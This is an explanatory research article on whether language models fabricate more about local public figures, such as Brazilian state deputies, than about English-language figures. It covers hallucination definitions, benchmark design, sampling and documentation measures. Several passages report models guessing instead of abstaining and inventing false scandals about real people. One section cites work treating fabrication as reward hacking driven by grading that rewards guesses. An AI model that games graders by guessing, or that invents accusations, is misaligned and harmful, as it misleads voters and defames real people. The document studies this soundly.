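# Do language models fabricate more about local public figures outside the English-speaking world?

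## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies train them on huge collections of web pages, books and articles, with more text in English than in any other language. When people ask chatbots about a person, the chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently. The question is whether they do this more often about politicians, journalists and artists who are discussed mainly in Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili or another language that isn't English.

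A voter might ask a chatbot what a second-term member of a Brazilian state assembly is known for. Two regional newspapers, both in Portuguese, mention her a few times a month, and nobody in London or New York has written about her. The chatbot might answer correctly that she chairs the assembly's committee on water supply. It might falsely claim that prosecutors charged her in 2019 with diverting money meant for school meals. It might attribute to her the real fraud conviction of a former mayor two states away who has the same name. Or it might answer "I don't know".

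The deputy is a local public figure, meaning a person who has a public role and is covered mostly by the media of one country, region or language. Her home language, meaning the language of the media that mainly cover her, is Portuguese.

### What can be wrong with an answer

The school-meals charge is a fabrication, which means a specific false statement, presented as fact, with no basis in any source the model was given or is known to have learned from. The mayor's conviction is an ordinary error because it has a source, which the model attached to the wrong person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) tests for this mistake using 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries. A biography under such a name can describe no real person even if each statement is true of someone with that name. Other ordinary errors include a garbled date or a mistake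 the model learned from an inaccurate newspaper story.

If the deputy changed party last spring and the chatbot names her old one, the answer is outdated information. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. That answer has been wrong since Paris 2024, but it isn't made up, because it agrees with everything the model learned.

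Omission is easier to miss. The reply about the water committee may be entirely true and still leave out the one law the deputy is known for. *PolitNuggets* (2026) breaks a political career into small facts, such as a term as defence minister from 2012 to 2015, and scores a biography on both correctness and coverage. Without a measure of coverage, a model could get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence about each person.

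Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The boundary is a little unclear because chatbots hedge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I am not sure" and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstention. It does not count answers that accept the question as written without a sufficient caveat.

Real answers are hard to sort into these categories because developers seldom publish their training text. A researcher can often show that a statement is false, but only rarely that it has no source at all. Most studies therefore count false statements of every kind together. In these studies a grader, either a person or another model, checks each answer against a reference source, the record treated as true, and marks it right, wrong or an abstention. Long answers have to be split up first. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits biographies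 into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. "She was born in Recife in 1971 and entered the assembly in 2018" yields three of them.

Researchers define "hallucination" in ways that give different results for some real cases. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) defines it as content that is false with respect to a chosen reference. Bang and colleagues define it as content that conflicts with the model's training text or with the material in the prompt. Naming the deputy's old party is a hallucination under the first definition, if the reference is up to date, but not under the second.

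### How a model writes a life it has hardly read about

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the model predicts its training text better, and it stores no separate record about the deputy. Each mention of a fact changes those numbers slightly. *Facts in Stats* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, describes recall as depending on how many times the training text contains a fact. Knowledge builds up through many of these small changes, which fade unless the fact appears again.

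The general form of a biography is much easier to learn than the facts of any particular one. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on artificial biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. The models first learned overall statistics, such as which birthplaces occur and which employers are common. Progress then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people in the data. The models began to tie particular facts to particular names only after this stall. At the same time, they began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in training, although with somewhat less confidence than for people who had.

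Real training text is far messier than that, but the lesson plausibly still applies. A model trained on text about thousands of politicians can generate likely details for a state deputy's biography, such as a law degree, a term on a city council, a party, a committee, and sometimes a corruption inquiry. The invented school-meals case would sound believable because real cases like it exist.

Some facts cannot be inferred from patterns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays, where each person has one right answer and 364 equally plausible wrong ones. The paper derives a lower bound on errors from how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has completed only this first stage of training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When asked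 for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. For someone like the deputy, who appears in a handful of articles, a large share of the facts may well occur only once.

All this concerns what a model learned in training, which a closed-book test isolates by having the model answer without searching. Many chatbots can also search the web, so their answers can draw on a newspaper article the model never learned from. Documentation is the amount of independent text about a person that a model could have learned from or could retrieve. Forty websites reprinting one press release add very little to it, because their text isn't independent.

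### Three questions in one

"Do models fabricate more about people like her?" could mean any of three things. It could mean that the prompt language, the language the user writes in, matters, so that the voter gets a worse answer in Portuguese than in English. It could mean that the deputy's country matters, so that models would fabricate less about her if she were American and had the same amount of press. Or it could mean that documentation matters, so that models would fabricate less about her if journalists had written more about her. Any one of these could matter while the other two make no difference.

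If a model holds the same facts about everyone but handles Swahili badly, only the prompt language matters. The model will make mistakes in Swahili about the presidents of both Kenya and the United States, and a Kenyan who types in English will notice nothing wrong.

Suppose a model works equally well in every language but doesn't retain facts that rarely appeared in its training data. It would fabricate as much about a county commissioner in Nebraska as about a town councillor in Piauí, Brazil, if equally little had been written about both. It might still fabricate more about Brazilian politicians on average, if fewer of them have been written about extensively, but their nationality itself would have no effect.

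A pure country effect is one that remains when documentation and language are equal. Even if a Brazilian and an American legislator were equally well documented and the questions about both were in the same language, the model could still do worse on the Brazilian by filling gaps with patterns learned from American politics. For example, it might assign the Brazilian deputy a district, although each Brazilian state elects its deputies statewide.

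Published work often divides the problem into two parts. In *NaijaFacts*, for example, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) ask models for Nigeria's fertility rate in 2023. A model that gives the figure in English but not in Yorùbá shows what they call a language effect, while one that lacks the figure in every language shows a knowledge effect. The distinction is useful, but a knowledge effect alone doesn't show whether the model fails because the question is about a particular country or because little has been written about the subject. Separating those causes requires comparisons designed for the purpose.

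A low-resource language has little digital text relative to English, however many people speak it. Chataigner and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They class Spanish and Chinese as high-resource, Hindi and Persian as medium, and Swahili and Tamil as low. Hindi is only medium despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Portuguese has plenty of digital text, so any difficulty models have with the deputy would have to come from a shortage of text about her rather than a shortage of text in Portuguese.

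"Non-English" and "poorly documented" therefore need separate columns. The home language of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, is Portuguese, but English-language newspapers and reference works have covered him for decades. A parish councillor in Lincolnshire lives in an English-speaking country but may appear in only three lines of a set of minutes. A study that compared Lula with the councillor would conclude that models do better on Brazilians, and one that compared the deputy with a United States senator would find the opposite. Neither comparison would show whether language or documentation caused the difference.

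Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into the labels in *INCLUDE-2.0*. "Region-anchored" facts are those about a region that major English-language reference works reliably record, including facts about internationally known figures. "Region-embedded" facts are found mainly in local-language or specialised regional sources, and include those about local historical figures. The researchers also warn against using a language as a proxy for a place, since Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic each serve several countries with different laws and institutions. The deputy's committee work is region-embedded, and Lula's presidency is region-anchored. The fair comparison for her would be, for example, an Ohio state legislator about whom similarly little has been written.

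### Knowing less and being less careful

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse two claims. One is that models know less about people like the deputy, meaning that they are less able to produce the right fact when asked. The other is that models are less careful about her and guess when they lack the fact, whereas they would abstain for somebody else.

The hallucination rate measures the lack of care. It leaves out the questions a model got right and looks only at the rest:

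hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

This rate therefore measures how often a model guessed on questions it could not answer. It counts all wrong answers, both ordinary errors and fabrications. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but adds partly correct answers to the denominator, which lowers the rate slightly.

Two models in *KGHaluBench* (2026) show that models with equal knowledge can differ widely in care. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.80% of the test's subjects, so on this measure their knowledge was equal. Llama gave false descriptions for 30.00% of subjects and Gemma for 58.67%, and both abstained on the rest. *KGHaluBench* calls these false-description figures hallucination rates, but the formula above gives rates of about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

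A model can make more false statements about one politician than another even when its hallucination rate is the same for both. Suppose it is asked 100 questions about a United States senator and 100 about the deputy. It answers 80 correctly for the senator and 20 for the deputy, and guesses wrongly on half of the remaining questions about each. That makes 10 false statements about the senator and 40 about the deputy, with a hallucination rate of 50% for both. If the model guessed wrongly on only a tenth of the remaining questions about the deputy, the count would fall to 8, below the senator's. A study that reports only the share of correct answers cannot distinguish these two cases. Afolabi and colleagues, for example, have their grader mark refusals as incorrect, so their scores measure knowledge but not how often a model guesses instead of refusing.

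Care also seems to have its own mechanisms inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal made the smaller model refuse almost every question, and strengthening the "familiar" one could make it invent facts about an athlete who does not exist. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, where a "can't answer" signal appears to be on by default and a familiar name suppresses it.

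One of their examples is close to the deputy's case. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model credited him with a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal even though the model lacked the fact itself. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the circuits they found explain only part of what the model does. If this account holds for local public figures, though, the risk may be greatest for people of middling fame, since the model would decline to answer about a complete unknown and would know the facts about a president. The deputy's name could appear in enough election results and roll calls to look familiar while the facts of her career remain too rare for the model to recall.

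Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, go further by treating this kind of hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. In ten openly available models, they found internal signs that a question was unanswerable, but in many cases the models answered anyway. Their questions were general and did not focus on people.

Kalai and colleagues look for the cause in how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis names both inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate the two by experiment. The incentive to guess does not depend on nationality or language. Any extra carelessness about the deputy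 would need another cause, perhaps abstention training that developers did mostly in English.

The evidence comes from four kinds of study. Biography tests include those of Shafayat and colleagues and Chataigner and colleagues, and local-knowledge quizzes include those of Afolabi and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues. Confidence studies, such as *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Election audits put voters' questions to working chatbots.

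## Choosing the people to ask about

No study can test every public person in Brazil and the United States, so researchers have to pick some, and their choice can predetermine the result. The most convenient lists contain people whose lives are easy to check because journalists and encyclopedia editors have written much more about them than about the deputy.

### 485 people with pages in 19 languages

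Chataigner and colleagues wanted to know whether models get more facts wrong in some languages than in others. They needed people whose biographies they could check in every language they tested, so they kept only those with a Wikipedia page in all 19. That left 485 people.

The researchers tested six openly available models from 2024, two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA-3, Cohere's Aya-23 and Alibaba's Qwen2. Each model wrote three biographies per person and language, each from a slightly different request. One request began with "Tell me", another with "Give me", and the third added "Please". The researchers did this once with translated prompts and once with English prompts that ended "in French", "in Swahili" and so on, for a total of roughly 330,000 biographies.

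After discarding answers that were in the wrong language or kept repeating the same few words, they had another model, Mistral-7B, split the rest into atomic facts and compare each fact with Wikipedia. The resulting score, called FActScore, is the percentage of atomic facts that the Wikipedia page supports, with a penalty for very short biographies. These are the averages across all six models:

| Language group | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Translated prompt, English Wikipedia | Translated prompt, same-language Wikipedia |
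|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource (e.g. Spanish, Japanese) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource (e.g. Hindi, Turkish) | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource (e.g. Bengali, Swahili) | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The middle column is probably the best guide, and the researchers also favour that set-up. In the right-hand column, a true statement can lower the score because the Tamil page doesn't mention it or because Mistral reads Tamil badly. The middle column is still rough. When the researchers scored English Wikipedia pages against themselves, the pages typically scored between 90% and 100%, when all should have scored 100%.

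The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the middle column, the smaller Aya model fell from 70.2% in English to 28.4% in the low-resource group. Cohere had not built it to support any of the languages in that group. The larger LLaMA model scored 66.7% in English and 67.4% in the low-resource group, so it had no gap by this measure. But its biographies averaged only 48 facts in the low-resource group, compared with 92 in English.

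The study provides evidence about prompt language because the same 485 people appear in every row, but it provides almost none about local public figures because of how those people were selected. To be included, a person needed a Wikipedia page in each of 19 languages, among them Javanese, Swahili, Tamil and Hungarian. The Javanese Wikipedia had only about 73,000 pages and the Swahili one about 80,000, against 6.8 million in English. World leaders and film stars can meet that requirement, but a Brazilian state deputy would not, even if every newspaper in Brazil covered her weekly. Portuguese also isn't one of the 19 languages. Chataigner and colleagues note that their list leans heavily towards American citizens and English speakers.

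So the low score for Swahili mostly reflects how models write in Swahili about people the English-language press has covered at length. The choice of national leaders in the study by Shafayat and colleagues creates a milder version of the same problem.

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) used nearly the opposite rule in *TailNLG*, which studies how well models turn database entries into sentences. They wanted obscure subjects, so they chose ones with few entries in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. One example is Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist. The rule finds people whom a 19-language requirement would remove, but it ignores coverage in other languages, so someone Turkish newspapers discuss constantly could count as obscure. A short Wikidata entry may also mean only that few volunteers have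 worked on it.

A very large pool lets researchers choose people at every level of fame. *ADAM* (2025) describes a database of more than four million people in nearly 600 languages, built partly because existing systems could not distinguish global icons from regional figures. Someone studying the deputy's case could sample from the regional figures in such a pool, if it includes her.

### Where to find the names

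Researchers can start with official lists, but few countries have a single good one. OpenSanctions' *As the CIA closes The World Factbook, we’re opening our global map* (2026) names only Denmark and Brazil as publishing a consolidated index of elected and other senior officials. Elsewhere, researchers have to collect names from separate government and parliamentary websites, which break. In two years, OpenSanctions, which compiles data on officeholders, rebuilt its program for reading the list of Cayman Islands supreme court judges three times, although the judges stayed the same.

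A parliament's own list usually covers all its members but nobody else. In *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026) identified 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021, only 87.5% of whom were elected members. The official directory leaves out the rest, including invited guests and members of the government without a seat.

Wikidata covers more kinds of people and more countries. OpenSanctions builds EveryPolitician, a database of politicians, largely from Wikidata. *Who is running the world?* reports that the database had 713,993 politicians, and *Brazil* gives 75,848 with a connection to that country. EveryPolitician defines a politician as anyone holding public authority, including judges and military commanders, so it leaves out journalists, artists and candidates who have never won.

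Wikidata's entries are also uneven. OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) contrasts the detailed entries of well-known politicians in countries such as the United States with the often incomplete ones of politicians in smaller or less digitally documented countries. OpenSanctions' *state deputy of Amazonas*, a page drawn from Wikidata, listed 55 people who have held that office in the Brazilian state. That is far too few for an assembly with 24 seats and decades of former members, and none of the first ten people shown had a start or end date. One of those ten, Eduardo Braga, went on to be governor and a federal minister, so anyone who sampled "state deputies" from this page could end up testing a national politician.

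Wikidata's coverage isn't sparse for every country outside the English-speaking world. Haider and colleagues found a birth date for nearly all of their German speakers and a party for 98%, but where they were educated for only 24%. A researcher who kept only people with a recorded education, in order to have something to ask about, would lose about three quarters of the list, and the people left would probably be the more prominent ones.

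Candidate registers include less prominent politicians. Brazil's electoral court recorded 28,971 candidacies for the 2022 general election, according to Inesc (2022), a Brazilian policy institute. The register includes the losers, who may be the least documented politicians in the country. It omits anyone who has never run for office. It also includes many people whose only public role was a few weeks of campaigning, and they should come off the list because they don't fit the definition of a local public figure.

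For journalists, musicians and community leaders, local press archives may be the only practical source. These archives omit people whose audience is on radio or in private messaging groups, and whole towns whose newspapers never put their back issues online. Selecting journalists requires extra care because a journalist's byline may appear on two thousand articles that contain no facts about her.

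Even with a complete list, it matters which part of it the researcher samples. In July 2026 ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, asked seven chatbots about candidates in all 27 states (counting the federal district) and for the presidency. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026), a news report on the results, says the chatbots hallucinated more about candidates for governor than for president, with the highest rates in the North and Northeast. ITS Rio had begun the project by choosing five states, Bahia, Goiás, São Paulo, Rio Grande do Sul and Pará. Two of those five are in the North or Northeast, compared with 16 of all 27. If the July pattern holds generally, a study that stopped at the original five would make chatbots look more reliable on Brazilian state politics than they are.

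### Pairing the deputy with a legislator in Ohio

Matching pairs each local figure with an anglophone one who resembles her in everything except country and home language. The deputy's match should have the same office, the same period in office, the same sex and about the same amount of documentation.

The Ohio House of Representatives is a reasonable place to look. If the deputy won her seat in 2018 and again in 2022, her partner should be someone who first won in 2018 and has won every election since. Brazilian state deputies serve four-year terms and Ohio representatives serve two-year terms, so matching on the number of terms would pair the deputy with someone who had been in office for half as long. Reporters would also have had half as long to write about that person.

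Her partner should also be a woman. Women won 190 of Brazil's 1,059 state assembly seats (18%) in 2022 (O Popular, 2022), while they hold about a third of state legislative seats in the United States. Two random samples would therefore contain different shares of women. If models make more or fewer mistakes about women, that would look like a difference between countries.

Documentation is the hardest thing to match, and measuring it takes some work. The deputy is mentioned only occasionally in regional papers, so Ohio representatives who have run for Congress or become briefly famous on national television are unsuitable, as are those who never appear in the papers. The best match may be the chair of a low-profile committee whom one or two Ohio papers quote about as often as regional papers mention the deputy.

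Some differences between the two will remain, so the test should use facts that exist for both, such as party, committee posts, year of first election and previous occupation. It should leave out districts, because only the Ohio representative has one.

Comparing a deputy in one country with a cabinet minister in another would confuse the effect of coverage with the effect of country. Suppose a model's error rate depends only on how much has been written about a person, so that in every country it gets 10% of its statements wrong about heavily covered people and 40% wrong about thinly covered ones. A study of Brazilian deputies and United States cabinet secretaries would find 30 percentage points more errors about the Brazilians, while a study of Brazilian ministers and Ohio representatives would find 30 points more errors about the Americans. A study of deputies and representatives with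 equal coverage would correctly find no gap.

The ITS Rio result suggests that the danger is real, since the error rate changed with the office while the country and language stayed the same. It also means that scores from *PolitNuggets*, whose sample consists of ministers, can't serve as a baseline for a test on state legislators. Models may also handle local politics poorly in English. Local Government Lawyer reported that Demos, a British think tank, found inaccuracies when it tested five AI services before the 2026 Scottish election.

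The drawback of matching is that it changes what the study measures. If Brazilian deputies typically get less coverage than American state legislators, matching on coverage removes that disadvantage from the comparison. The result can show whether a country effect remains, but not how much more often a Brazilian voter encounters a false statement in practice. A good study would report results from both random samples of each group and matched pairs.

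The comparison would also need many people. Suppose a model answers wrongly about 40 of 100 deputies and 30 of 100 representatives, with one question each. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of that ten-point difference is about 6.7 points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 500 people in each group, the standard error falls to 3 points, and the same difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Asking ten questions about each of 50 people is a poor substitute for asking about 500 people, because a model that lacks information about somebody will tend to get most of the ten wrong.

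### Namesakes and people who have moved on

A false biography can get a perfect score when two people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. A LLaMA model gave one Dick Hanley both dates. FActScore checks each statement separately, so it gave the paragraph 100%. The paper proposes grouping the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the real person who best matches them, and checking the whole group against that person alone. When human annotators applied this stricter rule to two open models, the scores fell by 8% to 16%.

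In that experiment, the researchers gave the models Wikipedia passages to write from, often about several people with the same name. Local politicians may be more likely to be confused with a namesake, because the better-known person may be the only one with a Wikipedia page.

Brazilian political names make this worse. Candidates choose a ballot name, which may advertise a profession, a religion or a political allegiance. DIAP (2026) studied these names among candidates for the federal chamber, and distinguishes them from the names winners later use in parliament. Correio da Manhã (2026) lists São Paulo state deputies including "Professora Bebel", "Donato" and "Reis", a very common surname. A question about "Reis" would test whether the model can guess which Reis the user means, and we would learn little about what information it has about the deputy.

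The list should therefore hold each person's legal name, ballot name and parliamentary name, and every question should add the office and the state. These details give the model a hint, so the questions about Ohio have to include them too. Wikidata has a "different from" label for people who might be confused with each other, but Haider and colleagues found it on only 4.8% of their speakers, and a missing label doesn't prove that a name is unique. They looked for a match on name and party first, then on name among members of parliament, then on name among everybody, and settled the doubtful cases by hand. People with namesakes should stay on the list and be reported as a separate group. Dropping them would be simpler, but they are the people most at risk of having a stranger's conviction attributed to them.

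People also change jobs and parties after a model's training text ends. Correio da Manhã reported that at least 12 of São Paulo's 94 state deputies, about 13%, had switched parties since the 2022 election. State legislators in the United States rarely switch. If the grader marks a deputy's old party as an error, a model with equally old information about both countries will look worse on Brazil.

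Elections can make a whole list out of date. Brazilians voted on 4 October 2026 to fill all 1,059 state seats (previewed in The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's 2026 electorate*, 2026), and the winners take office in early 2027. Ohio elected its House in November. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking about a fixed date, as in "Which party did she belong to in June 2024?", because the answer won't change. A researcher can also limit the list to people who held the same seat throughout a fixed period. EveryPolitician's data don't always allow this, because some of its sources give no end dates and those people's status is counted as "unclear".

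### Adding people who don't exist

The list should include some invented names. If a model describes the career of a deputy who never existed, the description must be fabricated. Bang and colleagues similarly test models on invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses and events, and count any information a model gives about them as hallucination.

Invented politicians also remove differences in coverage from the comparison, because nobody has written about any of them. Suppose a model makes up careers for 60 of 100 invented Brazilian deputies but only 30 of 100 invented Ohio representatives. Coverage can't explain that gap. The model may have a lower threshold for answering questions about Brazilian politicians, or the Brazilian names may sound more like those of real people in its training data.

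Because of that second possibility, the names need to be constructed carefully, and a chatbot is a bad source for them. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that models repeatedly invent the same few names. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a fictional expert, "Aris Thorne" appeared 93% of the time. Claude models favoured "Elena Vasquez", often alongside "Marcus Chen". These non-existent experts now have web pages, and Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author among 1,655 fake papers on Zenodo, a research repository, so a chatbot that searched the web for her would find many results.

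Banning a model's favourite names doesn't solve the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared the names in model-written stories with official registers of given names. When the prompt prohibited a list of familiar names, the share of characters in German stories who had a registered name fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. The models had mostly switched to names that nobody has, and if a question uses a name that sounds invented, the model being tested may detect that the question is a trick.

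It is safer to invent names by drawing given names and surnames separately from real registers and combining them at random. The researcher then searches the candidate register, Wikidata and the web for each combination and discards any that belongs to a real person. *FAME* (2025) does something similar for fictional actors and film directors in five languages, drawing their details from curated lists so that the model writing the biographies doesn't rely on stereotypes. The Brazilian names should be as common in Brazil as the Ohio names are in the United States. Invented names can't replace real ones, because a model may refuse to answer questions about an unfamiliar name but guess about one it partly recognises.

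### Testing on living people

The rest of the list consists of real people, and some of the answers will accuse them of things they didn't do. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, found false scandals among the 598,717 responses it collected about three German state elections in 2024. A researcher who publishes such answers as examples of errors puts a real name next to a false accusation on a web page. Search engines index the page, chatbots that search the web can retrieve it, and developers may train later models on it. Any of these systems may then repeat the accusation without the statement that it is false.

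Researchers can publish their rule for choosing people, the number of errors of each kind and the results for each group, which is enough for others to build a comparable list. They can keep the raw answers in a restricted archive for people who want to check the grading. Examples in the published text should use invented details, because removing the name often isn't enough to hide who someone is. In an assembly with only a few women, for example, readers could identify "a woman who chairs the water committee".

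Asking "What was she convicted of?" is more likely to lead a model to invent a scandal than asking "What is she known for?", because it presupposes a conviction. Questions should also keep to the person's public role and leave out her health and her children.

Reporting the problem to the companies before publishing seems right, although it may not achieve much. AlgorithmWatch told companies what it had found about the elections of 1 September in Thuringia and Saxony, then looked for changes before Brandenburg voted on 22 September. Only Microsoft's outputs changed. If a chatbot has accused the deputy of stealing money meant for school meals, there is a good case for telling her privately too, since she has the most reason to get it corrected.

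## Measuring how much has been written about each person

To match the deputy with an Ohio representative, a researcher needs to know roughly how many independent texts about each person a model could have learned from. No public source gives that number. Researchers often use statistics on whole languages instead, which are easier to find but are only indirect evidence of how much has been written about the deputy.

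### How much text each language has

This table lists the number of Wikipedia articles in each language in December 2026 and Ethnologue's 2026 estimate of how many people speak it, including as a second language.

| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Articles per 1,000 speakers | Active Wikipedia users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 million | 7,274,229 | 4.9 | 252,465 |
| Portuguese | 269 million | 1,192,174 | 4.4 | 7,430 |
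| Hindi | 611 million | 172,538 | 0.3 | 818 |
| Swahili | 95 million | 140,354 | 1.5 | 220 |

Portuguese has nearly as many articles per speaker as English, but three quarters of English speakers learned it as a second language. Per 1,000 first-language speakers, English has about 20 articles and Portuguese about 5. Hindi has far fewer than either language on both measures, with more than twice as many speakers as Portuguese and about a seventh as many articles.

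Article counts can badly overstate how much people have written. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, five times as many as the Portuguese one, but only 245 active users. Computer programs created nearly all of its articles. Counts can also understate how well models handle a language. The Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia has only about 1,600 articles, yet Afolabi and colleagues found that models lost less accuracy in Pidgin than in Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá, which all have more articles. Pidgin derives from English, so models can largely process it using what they learned from English.

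Common Crawl is the usual reference for web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English has 42.1% of its pages but only 18.5% of the world's speakers. German is also over-represented, with 5.7% of the pages and 1.6% of the speakers, while Arabic is under-represented, with 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers. A regional politician in Bavaria therefore has far more pages in their language that could mention them than one in Upper Egypt, although both count as non-English.

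Hindi has less web text than Arabic. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) puts six Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, at about 0.5% of Common Crawl combined. For Swahili, the best guide is FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of non-English web text. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) lists about 1.05 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili in it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, so all of that Swahili would make up about 0.007% of a training set that size. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

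These shares describe what crawlers collected, which differs from what exists online. Common Crawl says that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Estimates for the web as a whole vary widely with the method. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.6% of websites and Hindi below 0.1%. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20.08% of web content, Hindi at 3.77% and Portuguese at 3.16%, with a margin of 20% either way. The Hindi figures differ by a factor of at least 37. W3Techs counts websites, so a Hindi newspaper with a million pages counts the same as a one-page English site. OBDILCI's shares stay close to each language's share of internet users. The crawled share matters most for this question, because a model can't learn in training from pages that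 weren't collected.

Country shares are even harder to measure. About 55% of the web addresses in a Common Crawl (2025) archive use generic endings such as .com, which don't reveal a country. A count of .br addresses would miss any Brazilian newspaper that publishes on a .com site.

Much of the text may also come from a single kind of publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, reports that state media are a prominent source of web text in some low-resource languages. Their share is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have many other websites. In a language with little other text, a minister might have thousands of pages that all repeat the government's account of her. A page count would make her look far better documented than an opposition councillor, although very little of that text is independent.

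### How recall depends on repetition

The founding study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), tested whether a model answers a question better when its training text contains more documents relevant to it. The researchers used software that recognises people, places and other named things to count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "Which party does the deputy belong to?", those would be the documents that name both the deputy and her party.

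Accuracy rose strongly with the number of such documents. The pattern held across several question sets and training collections, and for models with up to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper reports a causal relationship as well as a correlation, which matters because questions about famous people could be easier for some other reason. It estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

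This method needs access to the training text, so later researchers have often used substitutes. Mallen and colleagues (2023), for example, ranked the subjects of their PopQA questions by Wikipedia page views. Draetta and colleagues used the length of Wikidata entries and set a separate threshold for each category, so an artist counts as obscure by comparison with other artists.

Draetta and colleagues then measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Across six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, obscure names generally had higher perplexity than well-known ones. This fits the older finding, but it is weak evidence about biographies, because a model can easily predict the surname "Reis" without having learned anything about the deputy who uses it.

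The evidence on stronger models is more about languages than individual people. When Afolabi and colleagues asked models about the United Kingdom and the United States in Nigerian languages, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all the knowledge they had shown in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. An English article about a Brazilian politician may therefore help one model answer in Portuguese much more than it helps another. A researcher should record the amount of text in each language separately rather than start with a combined total.

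### A hundred million statements from GPT-4.1

Researchers can't count the documents that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was trained on, but they can collect its answers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses GPTKB v1.5, a database built entirely from the model's answers. The database's makers asked GPT-4.1 in English for facts about one subject, then about each new name in the answers, and so on. This cost over $14,000 and produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million subjects, including 1.2 million people.

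To measure accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 statements from each layer (each step away from the starting subject). Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each one with excerpts from five web search results. It classified 75% as true and another 5.5% as plausible. The results for statements about people were similar, at 74.2% true and 19.3% false. Politics had the highest share of false statements of the seven domains, at 27.3%, but the paper doesn't give the sample size for politics, which could be as small as 11 statements, with 3 of them false.

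More surprisingly, the statements did not become less accurate as the subjects became more obscure. Fewer subjects had a Wikidata entry as the process moved further from its starting point, with an average of 43% per layer. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's accuracy "does not degrade towards the tail", where the tail means subjects that few sources mention.

The apparent contradiction with the 2022 study may arise because the researcher chooses the facts in a quiz, whereas the model chooses them in GPTKB. The model could make forty statements about a senator and three about the deputy, and be right about three quarters of them in both cases. But a voter who asks whether the deputy has a criminal record is choosing the fact, as a researcher does in a quiz, and the model may have no information about it.

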